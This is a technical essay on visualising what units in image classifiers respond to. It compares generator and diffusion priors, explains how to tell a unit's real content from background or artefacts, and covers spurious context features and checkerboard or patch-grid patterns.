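An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched over codes instead of pixels. They used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. The generator was trained to match each photograph's pixels and its features inside CaffeNet, and to produce pictures that a second network, trained to distinguish generated pictures from photographs, would classify as photographs.

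To visualise a unit with response *f*, the method freezes both the generator *G* and the classifier and solves

y\* = arg max [f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖],

where *y* is the code. The gradient passes from the unit back through the picture and the generator to the code. After each step, the procedure clips every entry of the code to a range typical of real photographs, which improved the pictures considerably.

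The results were the most realistic of their time, though Nguyen and colleagues judged this by eye. They chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit. Picture quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for a ResNet, perhaps because these networks are less similar to CaffeNet, on which the generator depends. A worse picture of a ResNet unit is therefore not evidence that the ResNet learned worse features.

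*DiG-IN* (2023) replaces this generator with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. For each object on a list, it generates eight images from the prompt "a photograph of a" plus the object's name. It picks the object whose images activate the neuron most and optimises the encoded prompt from there. The method is meant to show only one concept per neuron, and the list of objects strongly influences which one.

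### DEXTER: optimising the words of a prompt

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search over words. Their template is "a picture of a", followed by a blank, the word "with" and several more blanks. One round goes as follows:

1. BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, proposes a word for each blank. Its weights stay frozen, and a vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence steers its choices.
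2. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence.
3. The classifier scores the picture.
4. The gradient runs back through all three models and updates the 768 numbers.

Choosing a word is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. Carnemolla and colleagues use a standard approximation that supplies one. The approximation was too weak by itself, so they added a term that pushes BERT towards the word that has done best on average so far. This takes about ten minutes per class. A model that can read images then captions 50 of the pictures, and a language model turns the captions into a written report on what the classifier seems to use.

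To evaluate the prompts, they took 30 ImageNet classes for which earlier researchers had labelled the five most active features. All five belonged to the object in 15 classes and were spurious in the other 15. They generated 100 pictures per class and counted how many the classifier assigned to the right class. The average was 75% with the optimised prompts and 65% with the class name alone.

Using the class name as the prompt is a useful control because the classifier has no influence on those pictures. In the 15 classes with object features, the class name did almost as well as the optimised prompt (86% against 88%). A picture of a lion that the classifier accepts is therefore no evidence of what the classifier responds to, since Stable Diffusion draws acceptable lions anyway. The gap was much larger in the classes with spurious features (43% against 63%), so there the optimised words probably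 do reflect something about the classifier.

A prompt can only describe what words can express. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on an internal feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes. The feature's response reached only 1.4, compared with about 15 using other methods.

### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximising

Zhou and colleagues replace the search for one best image with sampling from a distribution of images. Let *p(x)* be the probability of image *x* under a model of natural images, and let *s(x)* be the unit's response. They want images that excite the unit to some chosen level on average, from a distribution as close to *p* as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

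q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where β sets how much the unit counts. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary pictures from the model. If β = 2, raising the response by 1 makes an image about 7.4 times as likely as it was before, relative to the rest.

EnergyDPS draws samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps and predicts the finished picture at each one. EnergyDPS runs each prediction through the network under study, computes the gradient of the unit's response and nudges the unfinished picture along it. This only approximates the formula, because nobody can compute the exact correction for the noisy stages. The method needs no text prompt or extra training.

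EnergyDPS was tested on 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, after each method was adjusted to reach about the same response. This is a good precaution because a method could otherwise produce attractive pictures that barely excite the unit. Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. The people's average rating was 2.9 for EnergyDPS and 1.9 for MACO. DiffExplainer, an earlier method that also optimises prompts, got about 1.95.

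### Telling the unit's content from the prior's

The formula for *q* shows exactly how the prior gets into the picture. Take two images of the same dog, one on a lawn and one on a kitchen floor. Their relative frequency among the samples is

q(lawn)/q(floor) = p(lawn)/p(floor) × exp(β [s(lawn) − s(floor)]).

If the unit ignores the background, the last factor is 1, and lawns appear in the samples as often as they do in the prior's pictures of dogs. If most of those pictures show a lawn, most of the samples will too. The lawn looks as convincing as one the unit responds to.

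Nguyen and colleagues trained their generator on ImageNet, so if most mowers there are on grass, it may add grass itself when it makes an image from scratch for the "lawn mower" output. This weakens their argument that grass in such an image should make us more confident that the unit attends to grass.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests how much a picture can change while a feature's response stays nearly the same. They added a second objective, similarity to a text about a great white shark, and kept the feature's response between about 16 and 18. As the similarity score rose from 4 to 41, the pictures' content changed markedly. The extra content came from a text prompt, but an image prior could add content in the same way.

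Fel and colleagues think the contributions of the classifier and a learned prior cannot be separated, so they take only the spectrum from natural images. Görgün and colleagues object to generators for the same reason and warn that diffusion models could add their own artefacts. But the reference photographs used in their own method, VITAL, can add a background just as easily.

### Why image-quality scores do not settle it

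Carnemolla and colleagues report a CLIP-IQA score of 0.94 for DEXTER, against 0.82 for the older pixel-based method of Mahendran and Vedaldi. The score is CLIP's estimate of the probability that the phrase "Good photo" fits an image better than "Bad photo". Computing it doesn't involve the classifier under study, so Stable Diffusion could presumably score about as well on a dog that it drew without any classifier. A second version adds the class name to both phrases, which checks whether the picture shows a dog but still doesn't involve the classifier.

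An experiment with a deliberately unsuitable prior supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues visualised their 100 features again using a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, although few of the features can have much to do with faces. One quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other barely changed, but the face-only prior still scored better than MACO on both.

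Scores from the classifier itself can also miss the problem. Görgün and colleagues added photographs from outside the class to VITAL's reference set and left ResNet50 unchanged:

| Outside photographs added | Correct according to ResNet50 | Correct according to CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% | 73 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% | 87 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% | 113 |

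The pictures got steadily worse, which can only be due to the reference photographs. ResNet50 accepted nearly all of them anyway.

### The faithfulness tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the pictures their method produces reflect the network being visualised. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary photographs and 1,000 with altered ones. They made the altered photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They then visualised all three networks with the same generator. The outputs for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and blurred objects respectively, while those for ordinary classes often looked coherent and natural.

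This is good evidence that the units can override the generator's prior, its bias towards whole, sharp objects in natural colours. But each unit tested had learned something that conflicted with that prior. The experiment did not cover cases where the background doesn't affect a unit's activation, and so nothing counteracts the prior.

Görgün and colleagues compared generated images of 90 hidden units with the 50 ImageNet photographs that excite each unit most. A VITAL image excited its unit more than one of these photographs did in about 56% of comparisons, against 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method. So VITAL's images excite the units strongly, but the test scores each image as a whole and can't show which part is responsible.

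In one of two tests, Carnemolla and colleagues started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The classifier still accepted 77% of the pictures, about as many as usual. This shows that the starting word matters little, but the test did not vary Stable Diffusion's own associations.

The second, more informative test used new pictures generated from the class name plus the most prominent visual cue in each written report. The share that the classifier accepted rose from 65% with the class name alone to 81% with the cue added, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 25 points for the gain. The share rose in 20 of the 30 classes, by as much as 81 points for "miniskirt". It was already 100% in seven classes and fell in three, including "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. However, extra words can change the whole picture, for instance by making the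 object larger, so adding an unrelated cue of similar length would have been a better control than using the class name alone.

They also trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced data and one on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older. The reports on the biased classifier mention both imbalances, as well as biases in skin tone that nobody had introduced on purpose. The report on the older group also describes the faces as too young. It would be odd for a classifier to associate youthful faces with people in their fifties, so this may well come from Stable Diffusion.

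Zhou and colleagues measured how far their samples move away from the prior. For one feature, the distance from unguided samples grew from 30 to 65 as the average response rose from about 6 to 16. Two unguided sets differed by only 0.3, so the guided samples don't merely reproduce the prior. But they accept that their explanations depend on the chosen prior, which may hide evidence that the model relies on but that looks unnatural.

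### Running the same unit under two priors

The formula for *q* suggests that comparing samples under two priors can separate the unit's influence from the prior's. Suppose lawns are nine times as common as floors behind dogs in one prior, and floors are nine times as common as lawns in the other. If the unit ignores the background, 90% of the samples will show a lawn under the first prior and 10% under the second. If the unit responds to lawns strongly enough to make them 20 times as likely, the shares become 99% and 69%. A lawn probably comes from the unit if it persists under both priors, and from the prior if it disappears when the prior changes. The comparison needs similar response levels in both runs and enough samples to estimate the shares.

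The second prior has to be able to generate the content in question. The face-only model could hardly generate a lawn for any unit, so a missing lawn would not be evidence about what the unit responds to. VITAL is unsuitable for a similar reason. Its matching procedure will leave grass out if none of the reference photographs contains any, however strongly the logit responds to it.

Changing β takes less work as a check. Raising it strengthens the unit's pull, which should make the features it responds to more common and leave the others unchanged. This can mislead when features compete. For one DINOv3 feature, samples at moderate responses showed green courts and line markings, often without a ball. At high responses, they consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. Someone who looked only at the strongest responses could miss the court, even if it raises the response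 a little.

One can also keep the prior fixed and change the network. Nguyen and colleagues visualised CaffeNet's "swimming trunks" output at many points during training. Early on, the pictures showed people against blue ocean, and after about 300,000 training steps they showed the garment. Because the generator stayed the same throughout, this shift must come from the network.

The two priors must also differ on the feature being tested. A generator trained on ImageNet and a diffusion model trained on pictures from the web probably both associate dogs with lawns, so a lawn in both results is only weak evidence that the classifier responds to lawns. Comparing either of them with MACO is better, because an average spectrum contains no information about which objects appear with which backgrounds. MACO's pictures may be hard to interpret unaided, but checking them for one suspected feature,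 such as grass, is easier. With DEXTER, one could write "indoors" into the fixed part of the prompt and see whether the optimiser still picks "grass" for one of the blanks.

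## Reading a class image for object and background

Comparing priors can suggest that the lawn in a class image came from the classifier, but it doesn't show how the lawn affects the classifier's output. The classifier might need grass to recognise a dog, might label an empty lawn "dog", or might merely give "dog" a slightly higher score when grass is present. Readers of class images often switch between these claims without noticing.

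### What an arm on a dumbbell could mean

Mordvintsev and colleagues used their dumbbell images to check whether a network had learned the right features. They said, for example, that a network should learn that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, and that its shape, size, colour and orientation don't matter. The dumbbell network failed by this standard because all its dumbbells came with a weightlifter's arm. The arm could support at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

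| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| An arm raises the dumbbell logit | The logit falls when someone edits the arm out of photographs of dumbbells |
| The network needs the arm | It fails to recognise dumbbells photographed without arms |
| An arm is enough | It labels photographs of arms without dumbbells "dumbbell" |
| Training never showed a dumbbell without an arm | A search of the training photographs |

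The class image supports only the first claim, and only if the arm didn't come from a prior. It can't support the second or third because networks that use the arm differently can have the same class image. For example, let *d* and *a* be the amounts of dumbbell and arm in a picture, each between 0 and 1, with the network outputting "dumbbell" when the logit exceeds 5. If the logit is 6*d* + 2*a*, a dumbbell alone is enough, but an arm alone is not. If it is 3*d* + 3*a*, both are required. If it is 6*d* + 6*a*, either is enough. All three logits are highest for the same picture, a dumbbell with an arm.

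The fourth claim is about the dataset, and anyone with the training photographs can settle it without running the network.

### Context that separates two similar classes

The practical question is often what context makes a classifier choose one class over a similar one. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) looked for such context in GoogLeNet in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, then tested some of their readings on photographs.

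"Activation Atlas" runs a million ImageNet photographs through a network and records the activations of one layer at one random position in each. It arranges these activation vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together, divides the map into cells, and averages the vectors in each cell. For each average, it generates an image that produces similar activations. It also estimates how much each average contributes to every class by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the class logit and adding up the products. The result is an atlas of small pictures, each shown with the classes it supports.

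In a middle layer, the pictures that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so water and buildings seem an easy way to tell the two classes apart. Carter and colleagues illustrated this with photographs of both classes but did not report testing it.

They also tested other pairs of classes. For each pair, they plotted the pictures by the difference between their contributions to the two classes, picked one that contributed much more to one class, and pasted a similar-looking object into a photograph of the other class.

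- Between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", something round, shiny and metallic favoured the diver. The same activations strongly support "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network uses its locomotive detectors to find air tanks.
- Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", a picture resembling a baseball favoured the shark. A small baseball pasted into a photograph of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".
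- Between "frying pan" and "wok", noodles favoured the wok. Pasted noodles lowered the frying pan's score less than the other patches had lowered theirs, as the smaller difference in contributions had suggested.

They then tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. A patch could also work by covering the original object, so they compared each patch with one of random noise.

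This is good evidence that the pictures pointed to real features, but it also shows that a reader can badly misname them. Carter and colleagues think the detector responds both to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If they are right, a reader who took the baseball for part of the shark's usual surroundings would have mistaken the object for background. They also warn that many comparisons yield no working patch and that they tested only one network.

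### Asking people which features belong to the object

A class image mixes everything that raises the logit. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) split the logit into separate contributions and asked people about them. In a ResNet50, each logit is a weighted sum of 2,048 values in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. A value's average contribution to a class is therefore its weight multiplied by its average activation on images assigned to that class. Singla and Feizi call these values features, and for each of 232 ImageNet classes they selected the five with the largest average contributions.

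The network was adversarially trained, meaning it had learned from photographs with small changes designed to fool it. When an optimiser alters a photograph to activate a feature of such a network, the changes tend to be visible and meaningful, whereas with an ordinary network they usually look like static.

Five crowd workers judged whether the feature in each of the 1,160 pairs of class and feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw a definition and examples of the class, the five photographs that excited the feature most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the photographs that an optimiser had altered to excite the feature further. The altered versions helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the optimiser strengthened the wires. Singla and Feizi called a feature core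 if most of the workers chose the main object, and spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

The workers labelled 160 features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

These labels show where a feature lies but not how much an ordinary classifier depends on it. To test that, Singla and Feizi added mild noise to each feature's region and measured the accuracy of a standard ResNet50. For "drake", a male duck, the network was right on 95.4% of the clean photographs. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The network evidently depends heavily on the surroundings of drakes.

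The broader results are less clear. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region, but this compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones. The noise also leaves the content visible, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect sensitivity to noise in that place.

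*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers labelled 630 of 5,000 features as spurious, and these were spread over 357 classes. One feature that seems to respond to mountains was labelled spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for the mountain, valley and volcano classes. A visualisation of this feature would look the same in all six cases. Whether it shows object or background depends on what the class name means, which can't be determined from the network.

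Singla and colleagues also ran noise tests on 42 networks and found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. This is a problem for the labelled features, which come from an adversarially trained network. That network's visualisations are easier to read, but it may rely on context more than the ordinary classifier someone wants to understand.

Later work uses the variation already present in photographs instead of adding noise. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang and Moayeri, 2022) sorts each class's photographs by how strongly they excite the class's spurious features, then measures the gap in accuracy between the two ends of the ranking. Across 89 models, mostly the same classes had large gaps, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the shared training data. *Sebra* (2025) ranks photographs in a similar way. Because there is no true ranking to compare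 against, it uses datasets with two known biases and checks whether photographs with both biases come first and those with neither come last.

### Context without the object

Altering a photograph has a weakness as a way of visualising context, because the photograph may already contain the feeder or the lawn, and the optimiser may only strengthen it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, started from a plain grey image instead, again with an adversarially trained network. They also replaced single neurons with principal components, the directions along which the training photographs of a class differ most. The logit of class *k* is then

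f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant,

where α_l is the contribution of component *l*. They maximised one α_l at a time, within a fixed limit on how far the image could move from grey. For one component of "hummingbird", the result shows a bird feeder and no bird.

Neuhaus and colleagues call a context feature harmful if it can produce the class label by itself (the third claim in the dumbbell table). They flagged a component only if its generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five training photographs with the largest contributions all showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. Reviewing each class took about 45 seconds. A second person checked the choices, leaving 322 features in 233 classes.

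They then searched nine million photographs for ones that contain the feature without the object. Four classifiers, three of them trained in the ordinary way, all labelled photographs of feeders and red flowers "hummingbird" when there was no hummingbird in them. Two of the photographs showed bees on a feeder and still got the label "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that the classifiers got wrong, so their collection shows that such errors happen but not how often. They also ran a small check without that filter, which gives a better idea of frequency. They gathered ten photographs each of feeders, buildings by canals and American flags, and counted how many the adversarially trained network assigned to the associated class. They then repeated the count after removing the flagged components' positive contributions from the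 logit.

| Photographs of | Wrong label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeders | Hummingbird | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Buildings by canals | Gondola | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| American flags | Flagpole | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten photographs is a small sample, but the deletion matters more than the exact counts because, unlike a generated image, it links the flagged components directly to the errors on photographs.

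A feeder is fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. A network can therefore learn context that most of its training examples lack. This weakens the guess that the 2015 network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm, though less than it otherwise would, because separating the logit into components reveals context from a minority of examples that an ordinary class image could miss.

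Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, including "dumbbell". Each photograph shows a context feature without the object, yet at least two of the four classifiers assigned it to the class. Neuhaus and colleagues count no spurious features for "dumbbell" among the workers' labels in Salient ImageNet. So newer networks can classify an image as "dumbbell" from some kinds of context alone, and one careful search for such context did not find this case.

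### Retraining without backgrounds

Removing backgrounds from the training photographs might make class images clearer. In *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) trained four copies of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on a 20-class dataset that includes an outline of every object. They trained the first copy on unmodified photographs, the second on photographs with black backgrounds, the third on photographs with random noise as the background, and the fourth on an equal mix of unmodified and black-background photographs. They then generated class images from all four networks with the same simple method, gradient ascent with a penalty on squared pixel values, and measured each network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

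| Training backgrounds | Validation accuracy | Class images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.81% | Mostly noise, with flecks of green for "potted plant" |
| Black | 83.55% | Ears and eyes for "cat", an orange pot and green leaves for "potted plant" |
| Noise | 78.95% | Sharper edges for "cat" but no recognisable cat, noise for "TV monitor" |
| Mixed | 88.84% | Recognisable objects with some surroundings, such as a table under the plant |

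Nielsen and colleagues conclude that removing backgrounds makes class images more recognisable. They judged this by eye and call for quantitative tests.

The experiment can't show that the first network relied on backgrounds, or that this made its class images unreadable. Retraining produced new weights, so the clear cat maximises a different function. The first network may have depended on ears and eyes and still produced static, because static was an easier way to raise its logit.

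The training photographs with noise backgrounds also contained no useful context, yet the network trained on them produced only slightly better class images. Removing context therefore can't be the whole explanation for the clear pictures. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that objects are easier to separate from black than from noise. The penalty may have helped too, since it pulls unneeded pixels towards zero, the background value in the second network's training set.

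The lower accuracies don't show whether the first network uses context. It may have gained 11 points over the second network by doing so, or the second may have done worse because it was trained without real backgrounds and the ones in the test photographs interfered with its classifications. To find out what the first network uses, one has to keep its weights fixed and change the backgrounds of the photographs it classifies.

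### Two directions in the same network

A fairer experiment would keep the network and the optimisation fixed and vary only how much the unit relies on the surroundings. *Probing the Probes* comes close to this. A probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a concept such as "boat". Its weights form a direction in activation space, which one can visualise like any other unit.

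The paper compares two ways to train probes on the same ResNet50. One uses only image labels, so the probe learns whether a photograph contains a boat somewhere. The other uses segmentations, which mark the boat's outline. Write *z* for the activations and *v* for the probe's weights. Position (h, w) contributes

φ(h, w) = Σ_c v_{c,h,w} z_{c,h,w},

where the sum runs over channels. Training on labels constrains only the total over all positions, so water can help as much as the boat does. Training on segmentations compares φ with the outline at every position, and a high value on water counts as an error.

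As expected, the images generated with the segmentation probes show less water around boats, less road around cars, and less grass or hay around horses. The network and the procedure are the same, so the difference must come from the directions. This is decent evidence that visualisations can reveal reliance on surroundings, at least when there is a second image for comparison.

Another test in the paper shows the extent of this reliance. The researchers collected photographs that a label-trained probe had wrongly classified as containing a concept, and trained a new probe to detect them. Although its training data included no examples of the concept, the new probe detected the concept with 74% accuracy on average over 148 concepts, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. For "car", the ordinary probe's generated image shows vegetation and road. When the researchers removed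 the part of that probe's direction that it shared with the new probe, the vegetation and road became much less prominent.

The researchers made these comparisons by eye and knew which probes should show less background. Heatmaps on photographs also revealed something the generated images did not show: probes for "building" often rely on the upper corners of the frame, which the paper describes as hard to detect with other visualisation methods. If a car probe relies on road, the network's activations carry information about roads, but the network's own car logits may or may not use it.

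### Blank backgrounds and busy ones

The background of a class image may look empty even when the classifier uses the surroundings, because regularisation suppresses pixels that raise the score only slightly. Suppose each pixel adds *g* times its contrast *x* to the logit, and the penalty subtracts λx². The best contrast is then x = g/(2λ). If the object covers 10,000 pixels with g = 1 and the background covers 40,000 pixels with g = 0.1, the class image shows the background at a tenth of the object's contrast, which is easy to overlook. In a photograph where both have full contrast (x = 1), the object contributes 10,000 to the logit and the background contributes 4,000, or 29% of the total.

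A busy background can also mislead, because the optimiser often fills spare canvas with more copies of object parts. What looks like tall grass behind a zebra might be more zebra stripes. Repetition at odd angles and sizes is a weak clue that this has happened, since real vegetation repeats too. Scenery may also have come from a learned prior rather than the classifier.

### Evidence against a class

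Some surroundings lower a class's logit, and an image made by maximising that logit doesn't show them. Suppose the streetcar logit is 3*s* − 2*w*, where *s* is the amount of streetcar and *w* the amount of water. Its class image shows a streetcar and no water, as does the class image for a logit of 3*s*, which doesn't depend on water. But given a photograph of a streetcar beside a harbour, the first classifier would produce a lower streetcar logit than the second.

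*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) explains why minimising the response instead often fails as a remedy. In many networks, a ReLU function follows each layer and replaces negative values with zero, so later layers receive zero whether a hidden unit reaches −1 or −100. The image with the lowest value therefore has no special importance for the network, and it is often meaningless to people as well. In the first layer of GoogLeNet, the photographs that inhibit a unit most look roughly like colour-reversed versions of those that excite it. People could learn to predict one from the other in that layer, but not in later ones.

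Hamblin and colleagues look instead for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at once, which they call maximally tense. They take the activations *h* of an earlier layer and estimate each one's contribution to the unit's response *f* as

S_i = h_i ∂f/∂h_i.

The sum of the positive contributions measures excitation, and the sum of the negative ones measures inhibition. If both are large for a photograph, the unit would have responded to it without the inhibition. For a curve-detecting unit, some of these photographs contain a curve of the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve elsewhere. Hamblin and colleagues then generate two images per photograph, one that reproduces the exciting activations and one that reproduces the inhibiting ones.

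For the streetcar, one would start from photographs that combine streetcars with water and see whether the inhibiting image shows water. The method depends on the contributions adding up to the response. For 20 random logits, Hamblin and colleagues found that the sum tracked the logit closely when they measured contributions at most layers, but poorly at the pixels. They also warn of false alarms when a network stores more features than it has neurons. Unrelated features then overlap, and the excitation and inhibition may only cancel the interference between them.

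### What MACO's importance mask adds

MACO fixes the strength of every wave, so its backgrounds are almost bound to be busy. Fel and colleagues therefore add a mask that makes unimportant areas transparent. To get the gradient for the phases, the procedure already computes the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the pixels at every step. Fel and colleagues average these pixel gradients over the run and use the result to set the opacity of each area.

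If the grass behind a dog stays opaque, small changes to those pixels affected the dog logit during the run. If it fades, those changes had little effect, and the grass may only be there because the fixed spectrum required detail. The mask therefore helps tell filler from content, but it doesn't show whether an opaque area is grass or more fur. It measures sensitivity on the generated image and its unfinished versions, not on photographs. The mask also removes nothing during optimisation, whereas the opacity method in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* penalises opaque pixels while the image is forming.

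The mask made no significant difference to how well the 174 people in the guessing test did with MACO's images. The test didn't ask them to separate object from background, so the mask might still help with that.

### From a reading to a hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks process generated images very differently from natural ones, so a useful hypothesis has to make a prediction about photographs. "The network thinks an arm is part of a dumbbell" is too vague to do this, because it leaves open whether the arm is helpful, necessary or sufficient, and what result would count against the claim.

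The weakest claim becomes testable when it specifies the unit, the feature, the photographs and the comparison: "In photographs of hand-held dumbbells that the network was not trained on, replacing the hand and forearm with plausible background lowers the dumbbell logit more, on average, than doing the same to an equally large area elsewhere outside the dumbbell." The second edit is a control, since any retouching might lower the logit a little. If it lowers the logit as much as the first, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the class image shows many arms.

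## Recognising fine-grained noise, grids and repeated fragments

Unlike an arm or a patch of grass, coloured static, a regular grid or a canvas full of ostrich heads in a class image doesn't suggest what to look for in photographs, and most people treat such patterns as artefacts to remove. That is usually right for grids but much less clear for static, because some patterns that look like noise to a person carry real information about the class.

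### Fine-grained noise

In images made without regularisation, such as the one CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper, the static covers the whole canvas and has no outlines. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent it, although a long optimisation run also tends to bring out some of what the unit genuinely detects.

The optimisation finds static so easily because tiny changes to many pixel values add up. A small change δ to the image changes the response by about Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the gradient for pixel value *i*. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 such values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and every g_i is either 0.001 or −0.001. If each value moves by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient, which is hard to notice, the response rises by about 1.5. Random speckle of the same strength, such as camera noise, mostly cancels out and typically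 changes the response by about 0.004. Static that follows the gradient is therefore nearly 400 times as effective, and camera noise will practically never match it by chance.

The same calculation explains why slight changes to a photograph are enough to create an adversarial example. Randomly shifting the image disrupts the static's alignment with the gradient, and blurring removes the static.

How much static appears also depends on the unit. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) visualised several parts of a vision transformer in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, using a total variation penalty, jitter, colour shifts and added noise. High-frequency patterns dominated the images for the keys, queries and values, which are the vectors attention uses to compute its results, and early layers looked much like deep ones. Units in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately,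 gave clear images. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network packs too many concepts into the 768 numbers it uses per patch elsewhere, and that the 3,072 in the feed-forward layer let it represent them separately. Visualising the feed-forward units is the practical remedy even if this explanation is wrong.

### Checkerboards

A checkerboard repeats every few pixels across the whole canvas, whatever else the picture contains. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced it to filters whose windows overlap unevenly. Take again a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time, here along a row of pixels *x*. Its outputs are

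y_i = w₁x_{2i−1} + w₂x_{2i} + w₃x_{2i+1}.

Write g_i for the derivative of the unit's response with respect to y_i. Each even-numbered pixel falls in one window and each odd-numbered pixel in two, so

∂f/∂x_{2i} = w₂g_i, and ∂f/∂x_{2i+1} = w₃g_i + w₁g_{i+1}.

If all the weights equal *w* and all the g_i equal *g*, the gradient alternates between *wg* and 2*wg*. In two dimensions the counts for the row and the column multiply. Away from the border, the number of windows that contain each pixel is:

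| | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

One gradient step then changes some pixels four times as much as their diagonal neighbours. A second layer of the same kind makes the gradient more uneven. Along a line, it follows the pattern 1, 3, 2, 3, which repeats every four pixels, and in two dimensions it ranges from 1 to 9.

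A filter two pixels wide at stride two gives no such pattern, because every pixel falls in exactly one window. The overlap is even whenever the stride divides the filter's width. The gradient also depends on the filter's weights. With weights 1, 2 and 1, the three-pixel filter gives an even gradient despite its uneven overlap, while a two-pixel filter with weights 1 and 3 gives an uneven one. Odena and colleagues studied the same arithmetic in image generators, where it affects the picture directly. Those networks rarely learned to balance their weights completely, and making the overlap even reduced the patterns but did not remove them.

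Odena and colleagues attribute the less orderly speckle to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and therefore sends the whole gradient to that value's position.

Random shifts are the standard way to reduce checkerboard artefacts. When Odena and colleagues ran DeepDream with the network at a fixed position, the artefacts were severe, and moving the network at each step reduced them. Real textures such as wire mesh remain when shifts are used, which helps to tell them from artefacts.

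An image generator used as a prior can also produce a checkerboard, even with random weights. Odena and colleagues found patterns that repeated every two pixels when only the generator's last layer was a deconvolution, and every two and four pixels when the last two layers were. Replacing deconvolution with enlarging the image and then applying an ordinary convolution removed both patterns. If a picture made with a generator contains a grid, looking at the generator's output with no classifier attached can show whether the generator is the source.

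Uneven gradients mean that the classifier is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, including when it classifies photographs. But photographs contain no pattern that lines up with those pixels, so it makes sense to call the checkerboard an artefact. Odena and colleagues wondered whether this uneven sensitivity makes adversarial examples worse, but did not investigate.

### Grids that follow a transformer's patches

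A vision transformer can produce a much coarser grid. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image becomes 14 rows of 14 squares. The first layer flattens each square and multiplies it by the same weight matrix, as *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) describes. This is equivalent to applying filters 16 pixels wide at stride 16, so each pixel falls in exactly one window.

We can still expect a grid for two reasons. The gradient for patch *p* is Wᵀg_p, where *W* is the shared matrix and g_p is the derivative of the response with respect to that patch's output. If *W* has small weights for pixels near the edge of a patch, those pixels change slowly in all 196 patches, which produces a repeated frame. The vectors g_p also differ between neighbouring patches, and nothing in the first layer makes a line continue from one patch into the next, so textures may break off at multiples of 16 pixels.

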